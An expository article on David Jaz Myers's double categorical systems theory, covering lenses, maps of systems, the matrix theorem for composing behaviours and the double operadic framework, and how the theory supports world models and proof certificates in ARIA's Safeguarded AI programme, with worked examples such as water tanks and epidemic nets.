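# David Jaz Myers and double categorical systems theory for safeguarded AI

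## Who David Jaz Myers is and the ideas his work uses

David Jaz Myers is a mathematician at the Topos Institute, which is devoted to research in category theory, the mathematics of how things compose. He is developing a general theory of how complex systems arise from simpler ones and how systems compare with one another. The theory covers differential equations, automata and random processes. Since 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this work under Safeguarded AI, a programme to find mathematical guarantees about AI systems in use. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*.

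Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, that nobody can prove an AI system physically safe from its inputs and outputs alone, and that the proof also needs a mathematical model of the place where the system acts. Different specialists build different parts of such a model, and the parts affect one another. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown in the epidemic model changes the demand on the power grid. Joining two such models therefore requires an exact definition of what joining them means and which facts about each remain true afterwards. Myers was working on that question before the programme existed.

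### Career

As an undergraduate at Oberlin College, Myers wrote *String Diagrams for Double Categories and Equipments* (2016), which extended a method of calculating with pictures to double categories, the structures on which he later built his theory of systems. In a string diagram, strings and beads stand for the terms of an algebraic expression, and one calculates by sliding the beads and pulling the strings straight. Myers proved that these deformations never change the value of the expression when the diagram describes a double category.

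He then earned a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University under Emily Riehl, finishing in 2022. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *David Jaz Myers* lists his thesis as *Symmetry, Geometry, Modality*. The thesis is in homotopy type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which types behave like spaces and a proof that two things are equal behaves like a path between two points. Chen's *Internal Constructions in Homotopical Type Theory* defines it as Martin-Löf type theory, a formal language for constructions and proofs, together with the univalence axiom, which identifies equivalence of types with equality. Myers then became a postdoctoral associate at New York University Abu Dhabi, where he applied homotopy type theory to protocols for topological quantum computing, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *David Myers*.

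Alongside this, Myers wrote a paper on systems in 2020 and worked on a book draft at Topos as a summer research associate in 2021. His main research question was what it means for a part of the world to be a thing, according to Topos Institute's *Get to know our Summer Research Associates* (2021). In February 2025, Baez reported in *Category Theorists in AI* that Myers, Sophie Libkind and Owen Lynch had written the proposal that ARIA funded and were moving to the institute's new UK branch. Myers is now a research scientist there. He and Libkind co-lead the theory area of ARIA's programme, according to *Sophie Libkind*, her profile at MATS, a research training programme.

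### A tank and its interface

Take a water tank that loses half its contents at every step. Let s be the number of litres in it and i the number of litres that flow in during the step. Two rules describe the tank:

- update: u(s, i) = s/2 + i
- view: v(s) = s/2

The update gives the next state, and the view gives what an outsider can observe, which here is the outflow. If a tank holds 4 litres and receives 3, it lets out 2 and holds 5 at the next step.

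In *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)*, Myers (2020) distinguished closed systems, whose next state depends only on the present state, from open systems, which also depend on outside inputs and expose some outputs. The tank is closed when its inlet is sealed, and its update is then s/2. With the inlet open, it is a Moore machine, the simplest sort of open system, which consists of a set of states with a view and an update.

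The tank's interface is a pair of sets, the possible inputs and the possible outputs, which here are both amounts of water. It doesn't include the halving. A pipe that holds the water it receives at one step and releases all of it at the next has a different update, u(s, i) = i, and a different view, v(s) = s, but it has the same interface, so it can replace the tank in any system built to use one.

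Programmers and hardware designers have worked this way for decades, as Myers acknowledged in *Categorical systems theory* (2021), a Topos Institute essay for general readers. He argued for extending the practice to the rest of science because it lets a modeller predict how a combination of systems will behave without examining the inside of each component. This works only if the systems affect each other solely through their interfaces, with no side channels.

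### Connecting two tanks

Suppose the outflow of the first tank now runs into a second tank of the same kind, which holds 2 litres. An engineer would draw a wiring diagram with two small boxes inside a large one, a wire from the edge of the large box into the first tank, and a wire from the first tank into the second. Each outlet also has a gauge, so both outflows remain visible from outside.

The diagram contains exactly two pieces of information. Writing o₁ and o₂ for the two outflows, they are:

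- outward: w(o₁, o₂) = (o₁, o₂)
- inward: w♯((o₁, o₂), i) = (i, o₁)

The outward map determines the large box's output. The inward map determines each tank's input. The first tank receives the external inflow, and the second receives the first one's outflow. A pair of maps of this shape is called a lens. One component can feed another only because the inward map can use the components' outputs as well as the external input.

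With 4 and 2 litres in the tanks and an external inflow of 3, the outflows are 2 and 1. The inward map turns these, with the 3, into inflows of 3 and 2. The first tank goes to 4/2 + 3 = 5 and the second to 2/2 + 2 = 3. For arbitrary contents s₁ and s₂, the same procedure gives

- update: ((s₁, s₂), i) ↦ (s₁/2 + i, s₂/2 + s₁/2)
- view: (s₁, s₂) ↦ (s₁/2, s₂/2)

The coupled pair has a set of states (pairs of numbers), an update and a view, so it is again a Moore machine. It has its own interface, and another lens can connect it to a third tank or hide the first gauge.

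A Moore machine is itself a lens. Its view maps states outward to outputs, and its update uses the current state to map an input inward to a new state. Connecting systems therefore means composing lenses. If a machine has view v and update u, the lens (w, w♯) turns it into the machine with view w(v(s)) and update u(s, w♯(v(s), i)). For the tanks, v and u describe the two side by side, before any water passes between them. Capucci and Myers (2026) stress in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* that this makes the coupling a mathematical object in its own right, separate from the things it couples. For example, replacing the second tank with the pipe leaves the lens unchanged, but the state (4, 2) now goes to (5, 2).

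Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, use the same series connection with a smaller machine, a two-state counter that flips whenever it receives a 1. Two of these counters connected in series, with a constant input of 1, pass through four states before repeating. The first counter stores the units digit of a binary number, and the second stores the twos digit.

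### Categories and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for composing any two arrows that meet end to end. Composition must be associative, and every object must have an identity arrow that leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. Interfaces and lenses form a category, with interfaces as the objects and lenses as the arrows.

In the Topos Institute essay, Myers traced the idea of an interface to the way category theorists treat ordinary functions. Substituting the constant 1 into f(x) = 1/(1 − x²) gives 1/0, which is undefined. Category theorists avoid this by including the permitted inputs and the type of output in a function's definition, so that two functions compose safely whenever the output type of one matches the permitted inputs of the other.

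A functor translates one category into another and preserves composition, so translating a composite gives the same result as translating its parts and then composing them. In the essay's example, a functor sends each circuit diagram to the relation it imposes between the voltages and currents at its terminals, so an engineer can compute the relation for a large circuit from the relations for its pieces.

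### Comparing systems

Lenses describe how to build a larger system. Determining whether the tank settles down, or whether a simpler model could replace it, means comparing one system with another. That comparison requires a second kind of arrow, called a map of systems.

Suppose the first machine has view v and update u, and the second has v′ and u′. A map from the first to the second consists of a function σ on states, a function h that translates outputs, and a function k that translates inputs and may consult the outputs as it does so. Two equations must hold for every state s and input i:

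- v′(σ(s)) = h(v(s))
- u′(σ(s), k(v(s), i)) = σ(u(s, i))

In words, looking and then translating must agree with translating and then looking, and the same must go for taking a step.

Many familiar notions are maps in this sense. A clock, for example, is a machine with states 0, 1, 2 and so on that advances by one at every tick. A map from the clock to the tank assigns contents and an inflow to each moment, and the second equation requires each value to follow from the one before, so the map is a trajectory. With a constant inflow of 3 and a start at 4, it runs 4, 5, 5.5, 5.75 and approaches 6. A map from a machine with a single state picks out a steady state, such as 6 litres with an inflow of 3, since 6/2 + 3 = 6.

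A simplification can also be a map. Forgetting the second tank gives a map from the coupled pair to the first tank alone, because the second tank doesn't affect the first. Keeping only the total amount of water is harder, because the total and the inflow don't determine the next total. The states (4, 2) and (2, 4) both contain 6 litres, but with an inflow of 3 the first goes to (5, 3), a total of 8, and the second to (4, 3), a total of 7. An update rule that also receives the second tank's outflow does work, since the new total is the old one plus i minus o₂, and k can supply that outflow because it can depend on the outputs. The simplified model then has a different interface from the original. Libkind and Myers criticise earlier frameworks for allowing maps only between systems with the same interface. They point out that this rules out even trajectories, since a clock and a tank have different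 inputs and outputs.

### Squares and double categories

The two equations can be drawn as a square of arrows. Each machine is a vertical arrow from its states down to its interface. σ runs across the top, and the translation of interfaces, h with k, runs across the bottom. The square exists exactly when both equations hold. For example, consider the map that forgets the second tank, starting at (4, 2) with an inflow of 3. Stepping first gives (5, 3), and forgetting the second tank then leaves 5. Forgetting first leaves 4, which also steps to 5.

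Squares also relate maps to wiring. For example, each of the two tanks has possible histories before anyone connects them. Under a constant inflow of 3, the first goes 4, 5, 5.5 and lets out 2 and then 2.5 over the two steps. Under inflows of 2 and then 2.5, the second goes 2, 3, 4. These histories fit the wiring diagram because the second tank receives exactly what the first lets out. If the second tank instead received 1 litre at each step, it would stay at 2. That is a valid trajectory of the tank, but no square connects it to the wiring. For the histories that fit, the square exists and joins onto the one above it to give the coupled pair's trajectory, (4, 2), (5, 3), (5.5, 4).

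A double category combines all this in one structure. It has objects, two kinds of arrow between them, and squares bounded by two arrows of each kind. Arrows of the same kind compose, and squares can be joined side by side or one above the other. Under the interchange law, four squares in a two-by-two block give the same result whether the rows or the columns are joined first. In Myers's use, the objects are interfaces, one kind of arrow is an interaction such as a lens, and the other is a map. Interchange then means that a modeller who simplifies a system in two stages gets the same comparison whether they do the wiring before or after combining the stages.

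How much a modeller can learn about a whole from its parts depends on the kind of system and the kind of behaviour. For the tanks, every trajectory of the pair comes from two trajectories that fit together. Libkind and Myers warn that in some theories the parts account for only some of what the whole can do.

### World models, specifications and certificates

In his slides *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, Myers lists designing complex systems and analysing their behaviour as tasks for the theory, which it handles through interactions and maps. He also lists specifying desirable behaviour and analysing whether a system satisfies it, and these tasks connect his mathematics to the vocabulary of the ARIA programme.

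A world model is an explicit mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system will act. Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit it, since any proof is about the model. A specification formally states which behaviours in that model are acceptable, for example that the first tank never holds more than 6 litres. A certificate is quickly computer-checkable evidence that the modelled system meets the specification. For a tank that starts with at most 6 litres and never receives more than 3 in a step, the inequality s/2 + i ≤ 6/2 + 3 = 6 is enough.

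## Open dynamical systems and the book draft, 2020 to 2023

The water tanks change in discrete steps and by a fixed rule. Other models change continuously or at random, and each kind has its own mathematics. In his 2020 paper, Myers gave one definition covering automata, Markov decision processes and differential equations, so the same accounts of wiring and maps apply to all of them.

### One definition for several kinds of dynamics

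A dynamical system, as Myers describes it, combines a notion of how things can be with a notion of how they can change. Theories differ mainly over what a change is. It might be a jump to a new state or a velocity, and it might follow a fixed rule or be random. A tangency is the package of data that settles these questions. Myers used the word doctrine for it in 2020, and Libkind and Myers used the newer name in 2025. It consists of

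- a category of spaces, which supplies the states and the outputs
- for every space, a category of bundles over it, where a bundle attaches a collection of options to each point of the space
- for every space S, one particular bundle TS, which attaches to each state the changes possible from there

A system then has a space S of states, a space O of outputs, a bundle I of inputs over O, and two maps:

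- view: v: S → O
- update: u: v\*I → TS

Here v\*I assigns to each state s the inputs that I assigns to the output v(s), so the available inputs can depend on the output. For instance, a lift whose display shows the top floor accepts no command to go up. The update selects a possible change for each state and each input available in that state.

The table shows what goes into the definition in each case, with a version of the tank as an example. D(S) stands for the probability distributions on S, and a manifold is a space on which one can do calculus.

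| Kind of system | Spaces | Changes | Update | Tank with s litres and inflow i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton | sets | next states | u: S × I → S | s/2 + i |
| Markov decision process | sets | next states | u: S × I → D(S) | s/2 + i with probability 0.9, s/2 + i + 1 with probability 0.1 |
| Differential equation | manifolds | velocities | ds/dt = u(s, i) | ds/dt = i − s/2 |

A Markov decision process models an agent whose actions influence what happens next without fully determining it. Its changes are the same as an automaton's. The randomness comes from the arrows between bundles, which return probability distributions instead of definite values. If the arrows return sets of possible values, the result is a nondeterministic automaton. In the first two rows, every output has the same set of inputs, so the lift needs a richer tangency. The tangency for differential equations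 lets the inputs vary with the output.

In every tangency, a system is a lens with S and TS on one side and O and I on the other. Composing lenses therefore connects systems of any of these kinds, without a new wiring rule for each kind.

In a June 2020 talk, *Double Categories of Dynamical Systems*, Myers also compared tangencies with one another. A deterministic automaton becomes a stochastic one when its next state is given probability 1, and this translation is exact. Euler's method, a standard way to simulate a differential equation in steps of length ε, replaces ds/dt = u(s, i) with the update s + εu(s, i). With ε = 1, it turns the continuous tank into the original one, since s + (i − s/2) = s/2 + i. Spivak (2015) had shown in *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* that Euler's method gives exactly the same result whether it is applied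 before or after systems are wired together.

A map that compares two differential equations exactly may compare their Euler simulations only approximately. Suppose the map sends each state x to x². Starting from x = 3 with velocity 1, taking an Euler step of ε = 0.1 and then squaring gives 3.1² = 9.61. Squaring first gives 9 with velocity 6, and the Euler step then gives 9.6. Myers noted that this mismatch is of order ε².

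### Foxes and rabbits

Myers's worked example starts with two separate populations. Rabbits r reproduce at a rate α and predators eat them at a rate β. Foxes f reproduce at a rate γ and die at a rate δ:

- dr/dt = αr − βr
- df/dt = γf − δf

Each system exposes its population as its output and takes its two rates as inputs. Now let the rate at which predators eat rabbits be proportional to the number of foxes, and the rate at which foxes breed be proportional to the number of rabbits. With constants p and q, this means β = pf and γ = qr. The lens that makes the connection is

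- outward: (r, f) ↦ (r, f)
- inward: ((r, f), (α, p, q, δ)) ↦ ((α, pf), (qr, δ))

Composing it with the two populations gives

- dr/dt = αr − pfr
- df/dt = qrf − δf

This is the Lotka-Volterra system, the standard model of predators and prey. The constants p and q are now inputs of the combined system, so another system, such as a weather model, could set them.

Unlike the tanks in series, the two populations form a loop. The definition is still not circular, because each output depends only on the current state. One can read off both populations, use them to compute all four rates, and then compute the changes. For example, with α = 1, p = 0.1, q = 0.02 and δ = 0.4, 20 rabbits and 10 foxes give β = 1 and γ = 0.4. Births and deaths balance in both populations, so neither changes.

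### Behaviours as maps out of a test system

A map from the counting clock to the tank is a trajectory, and a map from a one-state machine to the tank is a steady state. Myers generalized this by fixing a simple test system and studying all the maps from it into other systems. Each choice of test system defines one type of behaviour.

The counting clock shows its current count as its output. The corresponding clock for differential equations is ds/dt = 1 on the real line. A map from it to a system with update u consists of a path γ(t) through the states and a choice of input i(t) at every time, with

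dγ/dt = u(γ(t), i(t))

which is exactly a solution of the differential equation. The one-state system gives u(s, i) = s for automata and u(s, i) = 0 for differential equations, the usual conditions for a steady state in each field.

A clock that returns to 0 after k ticks gives periodic orbits, which are histories that repeat every k steps. With a constant input of 1, the two counters in series repeat every four steps, although the counter for the units digit repeats every two. To find the pair's orbit from its parts, one maps the four-tick clock into both counters, and the units counter then goes through its cycle twice. Both parts need the same test system because their histories must agree on the wire between them at every tick.

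### The matrix theorem

Myers's main theorem is that behaviours of this sort compose by matrix arithmetic. It generalises the main result of the 2015 paper, in which Spivak counted the steady states of a machine for each input and output and put the counts in a matrix, with inputs as rows and outputs as columns. Spivak proved that connecting machines in series multiplies their matrices. Placing machines side by side and feeding outputs back as inputs also correspond to standard matrix operations.

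Here is an illustration made up for the reader. A heater has three settings, off, low and high. Its input is 1 when the power is on and 0 when it isn't, and its output is 1 when it gives off heat. A power cut switches it off, and it doesn't restart by itself. The heater's output runs into an alarm, which is either silent or ringing and has output 1 when it rings. Heat sets the alarm off, and afterwards it keeps ringing. The steady states are

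| Input | Heater, output 0 | Heater, output 1 | Alarm, output 0 | Alarm, output 1 | Pair, output 0 | Pair, output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Writing each matrix with a semicolon between its rows, the pair's matrix is the product

(1 0; 1 2) × (1 1; 0 1) = (1 1; 1 3)

The 3 counts the steady states with the power on and the alarm ringing. In a steady state, the hidden wire between heater and alarm carries a constant value. If that value is 0, the heater is off and the alarm can keep ringing without heat, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 steady state. If it is 1, the heater is on low or high and the alarm rings, which gives 2 × 1 = 2. The counts multiply within each case because any heater state that matches the wire's value can pair with any alarm state that matches it. The two cases add because the wire can't carry 0 and 1 at once,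 so no steady state is counted twice.

The saving grows with the size of the network. Spivak gave the example of six neurons with three states each, connected to the outside by four input wires that each carry one of two signals. A table of the whole system's updates needs 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664 rows, while the matrix of its steady states is 16 by 16.

Counting is of little use for trajectories, since a differential equation usually has infinitely many. Myers therefore replaced the numbers with the sets of behaviours themselves. In Myers's July 2020 slides, for a second talk titled *Double Categories of Dynamical Systems*, he called the result a matrix of sets. Its formal version is a span, a set X with one function to a set V and another to a set W, which sorts the elements of X into boxes labelled by pairs (v, w). To compose it with a span Y from W to U, one uses the formula for multiplying matrices,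 with pairs in place of products and disjoint unions in place of sums:

(X ∘ Y)ᵥᵤ = Σ_w Xᵥ_w × Y_wᵤ

For trajectories, w is the whole history of the signal on the hidden wire.

The theorem has one condition, that the test system must expose its entire state. Suppose a clock showed the same blank face at every tick. A map translates outputs by a function, so this clock could detect only histories in which the output never changes. If a counter that keeps flipping between 0 and 1 is connected to an alarm that is already ringing, the alarm's output stays at 1, so the blank clock has a map to the combined system. It has no matching map to the counter, whose output alternates, so the parts would not account for a behaviour of the combined system. A clock that shows the time avoids this problem because the signal on the hidden wire between the counter and the alarm can then vary with the time shown.

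For differential equations, the theorem means that solving each part in terms of its inputs and then substituting gives the same solutions as substituting first and then solving. Myers connected this with the work of the control theorist Jan Willems, who described a system by its possible trajectories and the variables they expose, and joined systems through shared variables. Myers sketched a proof that taking solutions turns a system with inputs and outputs into one of Willems's kind.

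He also suggested that the theorem might speed up simulations of large systems with many identical parts, since a program could solve each kind of part once and reuse the solution. The paper leaves this to future work, and in the slides he asked whether it would work at all. The theorem guarantees that the pieces fit together, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to compute them. A part's solution has to cover every input history that its neighbours might produce, and for a differential equation there are infinitely many.

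### The book draft and the 2023 lecture

Myers then developed the theory in a book, *Categorical Systems Theory*. The Topos Institute describes it as an open-access book on modelling complex systems with category theory that focuses on richer descriptions of the interfaces between people and parts. The book formally defines dynamical systems, systems theories and doctrines. Its fifth chapter treats behaviours as maps out of a test system, and Libkind and Myers cite that chapter as the starting point for their own planned work on behaviours. The book is still a draft, and nLab, a wiki on category theory, listed it as a book project in February 2026.

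In his 2021 essay for the Topos Institute, Myers divided research in the field into two efforts. One is to bring more kinds of model into the framework, which means working out a suitable interface for each. The other is to find mathematical structures that describe interfaces and interactions more faithfully. A tangency helps with the first effort only for systems that have inputs and outputs, and many scientific models have neither.

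In a 2023 lecture, *Doctrines of Dynamical Systems*, Myers took up those other models. He used "doctrine" more broadly than he had in 2020, to mean a set of answers to six questions: what a system is, what its interface is, how interfaces can be connected, how systems compose along those connections, what a map between systems is, and when maps compose along the same connections. He also distinguished three general ways to compose systems.

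The outputs of some systems set the inputs of others, as in the tank and fox examples. Lenses describe these connections, and the method works for automata, Markov decision processes and differential equations.

In **variable sharing**, systems constrain the same variables, and none has to cause another's behaviour. Suppose a battery imposes V = 10 − 3I on its voltage and current, and a resistor imposes V = 2I. Sharing both variables gives I = 2 and V = 4, and it would be arbitrary to call the voltage an input to one and an output of the other. Spans describe these connections. Myers classed Willems's systems as variable sharing, along with the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian systems of physics.

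In **port plugging**, systems are diagrams with loose ends, called ports, and connecting systems glues their ports together. Examples include circuit diagrams, stock-flow models and Petri nets, which show how tokens or chemical species turn into one another. These systems are represented mathematically by cospans, which are spans with the arrows reversed. A cospan's arrows run from the ports into the diagram, whereas a span's run from the system's possible behaviours out to the variables it exposes.

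A model can begin in one style and end in another. For example, engineers plug circuit diagrams together at their terminals, but the voltages and currents compose by sharing variables. In the lecture, Myers observed that theorems for deducing the behaviour of a whole from its parts generally translate some other style into variable sharing. The matrix theorem fits this pattern. The wire between two tanks has a direction, but once the tanks' histories are known, it only matters whether both histories show the same flow through the wire.

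### A fault in the early examples and its repair

The early theory contained a technical mistake about composing three spans, which Myers has since acknowledged. Suppose three machines in series have steady states a, b and c. Joining the first two machines before the third gives the steady state ((a, b), c), while joining the last two first gives (a, (b, c)). These contain the same information but aren't equal, so composition of spans is associative only up to isomorphism, a reversible translation from one form to the other.

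A double category can accommodate this if the spans are its loose arrows, which compose with associativity only up to isomorphism. Its tight arrows compose with strict associativity. Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026) state in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* that Myers, in his early examples, made spans the tight arrows and assumed that they were strict.

The mistake had a reason. An interaction has to take systems with the inner interface and return systems with the outer one, so it behaves like a function, and functions are tight. Myers translated between double categories using an ordinary double functor, which sends tight arrows to tight arrows, so the interactions had to be tight as well. But his 2020 paper also described lenses as a kind of span, which makes them loose.

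The 2026 paper resolves the conflict with the twisted double functor, a new kind of translation that sends loose arrows to tight ones and tight arrows to loose ones. An interaction can then be loose, as a span should be, and still act on systems like a function. A map between interfaces is tight, but it corresponds to something more like a relation, which is loose, because many maps of systems may lie over it, or none. The definition also includes the isomorphisms needed to keep track of rebracketing. Swapping the two directions of the original double category wouldn't have worked, because the result is a valid double category only if both directions are strict.

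The fault affects the general construction, which has to handle the behaviours themselves, but not counts such as those for the heater and the alarm, because isomorphic sets have the same number of elements. Lambert and colleagues credit Libkind and Myers with resolving the strictness problem in 2025 with a different device, the double barrel, which places systems and their interactions together in one larger double category. They give constructions from each approach to the other and conjecture that these are mutually inverse. Libkind and Myers left for a later paper the general theory of behaviours as maps out of test systems, which would extend the 2020 theorem to their new framework.

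## The ARIA project and the double operadic theory, 2024 to 2025

In his 2023 lecture, Myers sorted scientific models by how their parts connect. Safeguarded AI needed several of these kinds of models to work together.

### The programme's original plan

Under the original plan, an AI would propose a controller for a physical system, such as an electricity grid, and a gatekeeper would let the controller run only if there was a proof that it met a specification relative to a world model. ARIA described the gatekeeper as a workflow in which frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, do much of the work. Some would help human experts write the world model and the specification. Others would search for the proof and write it as a certificate that a formally verified program could check. A training process would also turn a powerful model into a controller that is easier to prove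 things about.

Dalrymple preferred proof to testing because a test covers only the cases that somebody tries. Even if testers find no fault after putting a million questions to an AI model, a user may phrase a request in a new way that exposes one. A proof can cover infinitely many cases. The inequality for the water tank covers every permitted starting level and inflow, but only in the mathematical model of the tank. If that model leaves out rain, the real tank can overflow even though the proof is correct.

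The programme had three technical areas. TA1 would supply the modelling language, its software and the proof checker, TA2 would do the machine learning, and TA3 would apply the results. ARIA hoped to show, by the end of the programme, an AI tool beating existing practice in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials.

### What the theory strand had to deliver

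The theory part of TA1, called TA1.1, came first because the other teams needed its results. As Dalrymple explained in *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), those teams would program the language, design its user interface, train AI systems to work in it and apply it to real problems.

TA1.1 had to define a syntax and a semantics. The syntax specifies how to write models, combine them and track their versions, as programmers do with code. The semantics gives each model an exact mathematical meaning. According to ARIA, the definitions had to cover world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and certificates in a single dissertation-length document.

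ARIA also wanted models that soundly overapproximate reality, meaning they allow everything the real system might do and perhaps more. If an engineer knows only that the tank loses between 40% and 60% of its water at each step, a sound model allows every loss in that range, so a proof about the model covers the real tank whatever the exact figure is. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the upper limit on the water level rises from 6 litres to 7.5, since 0.6 × 7.5 + 3 = 7.5.

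At a workshop in March 2024, researchers were converging on double categories, with one for systems and another for specifications. A certificate would be a comparison between the behaviours a system can have and those its specification allows. A month later, ARIA opened a grant round of up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 applicants, according to *ARIA's Safeguarded AI grant program is accepting* (2024). ARIA eventually listed 22 TA1.1 projects, on subjects from probability to programming languages.

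### Myers's project

Myers leads the project *Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI*. His team consists of Lynch, Libkind and David Spivak at Topos Research UK and James Fairbanks at the University of Florida. They mainly aim to build a framework in which stakeholders, subject experts and software together model the environment where an AI system will work, in a form other people can understand and audit. They also committed to adding formal verification, designing file formats for models, and studying when one model can stand in for another, which ARIA calls model surrogacy.

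For example, suppose two of the halving tanks stand side by side, each with its own inflow. If t is their total contents, the total after one step is t/2 plus both inflows, so a single large tank with the same rule can replace the pair if only the total matters. Adding up the contents is a map of systems, and the surrogacy check consists of verifying its two equations. If the second tank instead loses only a quarter of its contents at each step, the check fails because the next total depends on how the water is divided between the tanks.

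The team planned to study such checks for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches. In a heated room, for example, the temperature changes continuously while a thermostat turns the heating on and off.

Other ARIA teams built on the same theory. Matteo Capucci led a project on logics for specifications that used the theory as a guide. In *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* (2025), the philosopher David Corfield treated it as central to the approach to guarantees.

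### Two older approaches

Libkind and Myers set out the framework in May 2025 and named it the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS. It combines two older ways of composing systems.

One approach uses an operad, a collection of patterns for combining several things into one. Here the patterns are wiring diagrams, and an algebra for the operad supplies the systems that go in the boxes and a rule for computing the combined system. As with lenses, the wiring is separate from the components. But the usual version has only a set of systems for each interface, with no maps between the systems, so it can build the pair of tanks but can't express that one large tank can replace the pair.

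The other approach is a process theory, in which a system is an arrow from an input interface to an output interface, and composing arrows connects systems end to end. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis used double categories to add maps between systems with different interfaces. A modeller still has to divide every interface into inputs and outputs, and the theory doesn't represent the wiring separately from the systems. As a result, modellers tend to design an interface for one particular connection. Libkind and Myers cite a diagram by Baez and Jade Master in which one part of a system has two labels, 4 and 5, only because it joins two parts of its neighbour. With a different neighbour, the modeller might have to relabel it.

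Baez (2025), in *Double Categories of Open Systems*, agrees that inputs and outputs suit engineered systems better than natural ones. In physics, if one system can affect another, the second can generally affect the first. He points out that a process theory can include extra operations that turn inputs into outputs, which makes the distinction between them a convention. But he too regards operads as more flexible for patterns other than end-to-end connection.

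### Six questions and one structure

Defining a systems theory in Libkind and Myers's sense means answering the six questions from Myers's 2023 lecture. The table gives the answers for Moore machines and Petri nets. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others.

| Question | Moore machines | Petri nets |
|---|---|---|
| What is a system? | States with a view and an update | Places and transitions, with ports that expose some of the places |
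| What is an interface? | A set of inputs and a set of outputs | A finite set of ports |
| How do interfaces connect? | Through a lens | Through junctions where ports meet |
| How do systems compose? | The lens computes each machine's input | Places that meet at a junction merge |
| What is a map? | A function on states that respects view and update, with translations of inputs and outputs | Functions on places and transitions that preserve what each transition takes and gives, with a matching function on ports |
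| When do maps compose? | When their translations fit the lenses | When a function on junctions fits the functions on ports |

Libkind and Myers put all the answers into one structure. It adds systems and their maps to the double category of interfaces, and the interactions act on the systems. Applying two interactions in turn gives the same result, up to isomorphism, as combining them and then applying the combination. Interactions also act on maps, so comparisons between parts can produce comparisons between whole systems. Systems can also be placed side by side without interacting, which lets a diagram with several inner boxes act on several systems.

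Numbers act on vectors in a similar way, since doubling a vector and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. In algebra, a collection with such an action is called a module, so Libkind and Myers call their structure a module of systems. Its formal name is a symmetric monoidal loose right module over a symmetric monoidal double category. "Symmetric monoidal" means things can be placed side by side in any order, "loose" means the interactions are the loose arrows, and "right" means they act from one side only.

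### Infection and recovery

Libkind and Myers illustrate the theory with nets that model the spread of a disease, in which each token represents a person. The infection net has places S, for susceptible people, and I, for infected people. Its one transition takes a token from each place and puts two in I. The recovery net has places I and R, where R is for recovered people, and its transition moves a token from I to R. Each net has a port for each of its places.

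Side by side, the nets have four places and four ports. The wiring diagram has three junctions, one for S, one for R and one where the two ports for I meet. The two copies of I merge, so the combined net has 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 places, and it keeps both transitions:

- infection: S + I → 2I
- recovery: I → R

This is the SIR model, a standard model of epidemics. With 9 susceptible people and 1 infected, an infection changes the state from (9, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0), and a recovery then changes it to (8, 1, 1). Formally, the wiring diagram is a cospan, which consists of the set of junctions and two functions into it, one from the four inner ports and one from the three outer ports of the combined net.

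A map that sends both S and R to S simplifies this model, so that people who recover can catch the disease again. Every sequence of events in the SIR model is also possible in the simpler model, but not the reverse. With one susceptible and one infected person, for example, the SIR model allows only one infection, while the simpler model lets infection and recovery alternate forever. The simpler model is therefore an overapproximation. A proof that it never has more than a certain number of people infected at once also holds for the SIR model, but a danger found in it may not occur in the SIR model.

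Maps between nets and maps between wiring diagrams also compose to give maps between the resulting models. Suppose a modeller extends the SIR model with a net that moves tokens from I to D, for people who die, and a fourth junction for D. The original nets embed in the larger collection of nets, and the original diagram embeds in the larger diagram. Composing these two embeddings gives an embedding of the SIR model in the new one.

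When a lens connects two of the two-state counters, the numbers of states multiply to give 2 × 2 = 4, because each state of the pair includes a state of both counters. In the epidemic, the numbers of places add up, less the one lost in the merger. A lens also lets each machine update only its own state. One counter can use the other's output but can't reset the other counter, whereas infection and recovery both change the number of tokens in I.

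A lens can also hide part of the pair's output. If only the units digit is visible and the input is always 1, histories that start at 0 and at 2 both show 0, 1, 0, 1. DOTS represents them as two different maps from the clock with the same translation of interfaces.

### What a doctrine adds

Defining a module of systems by hand means specifying all the interactions and maps and proving that they fit together. A doctrine, in the 2025 sense, is a recipe for constructing the module from much less data. For port plugging, the data are a category whose objects can be glued together, such as Petri nets or circuit diagrams. For variable sharing, they are a category in which one can require two variables to be equal. For systems that compose by lenses, they are a tangency.

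The recipe also turns a suitable translation from one set of data to another into a translation between the modules, with no separate proof that it respects the wiring. Euler's method for simulating differential equations arises this way. Libkind and Myers expect that the more accurate Runge-Kutta method does too, which would recover a theorem that Timothy Ngotiaoco proved directly in 2017.

An auditor would want the wiring only to connect systems, but without restrictions these recipes allow more. Port plugging, for example, would let Petri nets join along any smaller net, including one with its own transitions, so an interaction might contain another disease. Libkind and Myers therefore limit interactions to free ones, which contain only what follows from a chosen set of port types. For Petri nets, this leaves gluing along places. Libkind and Myers observe that free interactions are the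 wiring diagrams researchers already use, with directed wires for machines and undirected wires for port plugging and variable sharing.

At a category theory conference in 2025, Myers compared this arrangement with mathematical logic. The axioms for a group form a theory, and a particular group is a model of it. In his analogy, a systems theory corresponds to the axioms, a system to a model, and a system's behaviour to an element of the model. He added that specifications, like behaviours, compose by sharing variables. For the tanks in series, limits on the first tank's outflow and the second tank's inflow constrain the same variable.

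### Open points in the theory

Despite the theory's name, the 2025 paper is mostly about modules rather than algebras of double operads. Libkind and Myers chose modules because they simplify the constructions, and they state that these constructions are enough to give algebras of double operads. They conjecture that the two notions are equivalent under certain technical conditions, but warn that they differ more here than they do for ordinary categories.

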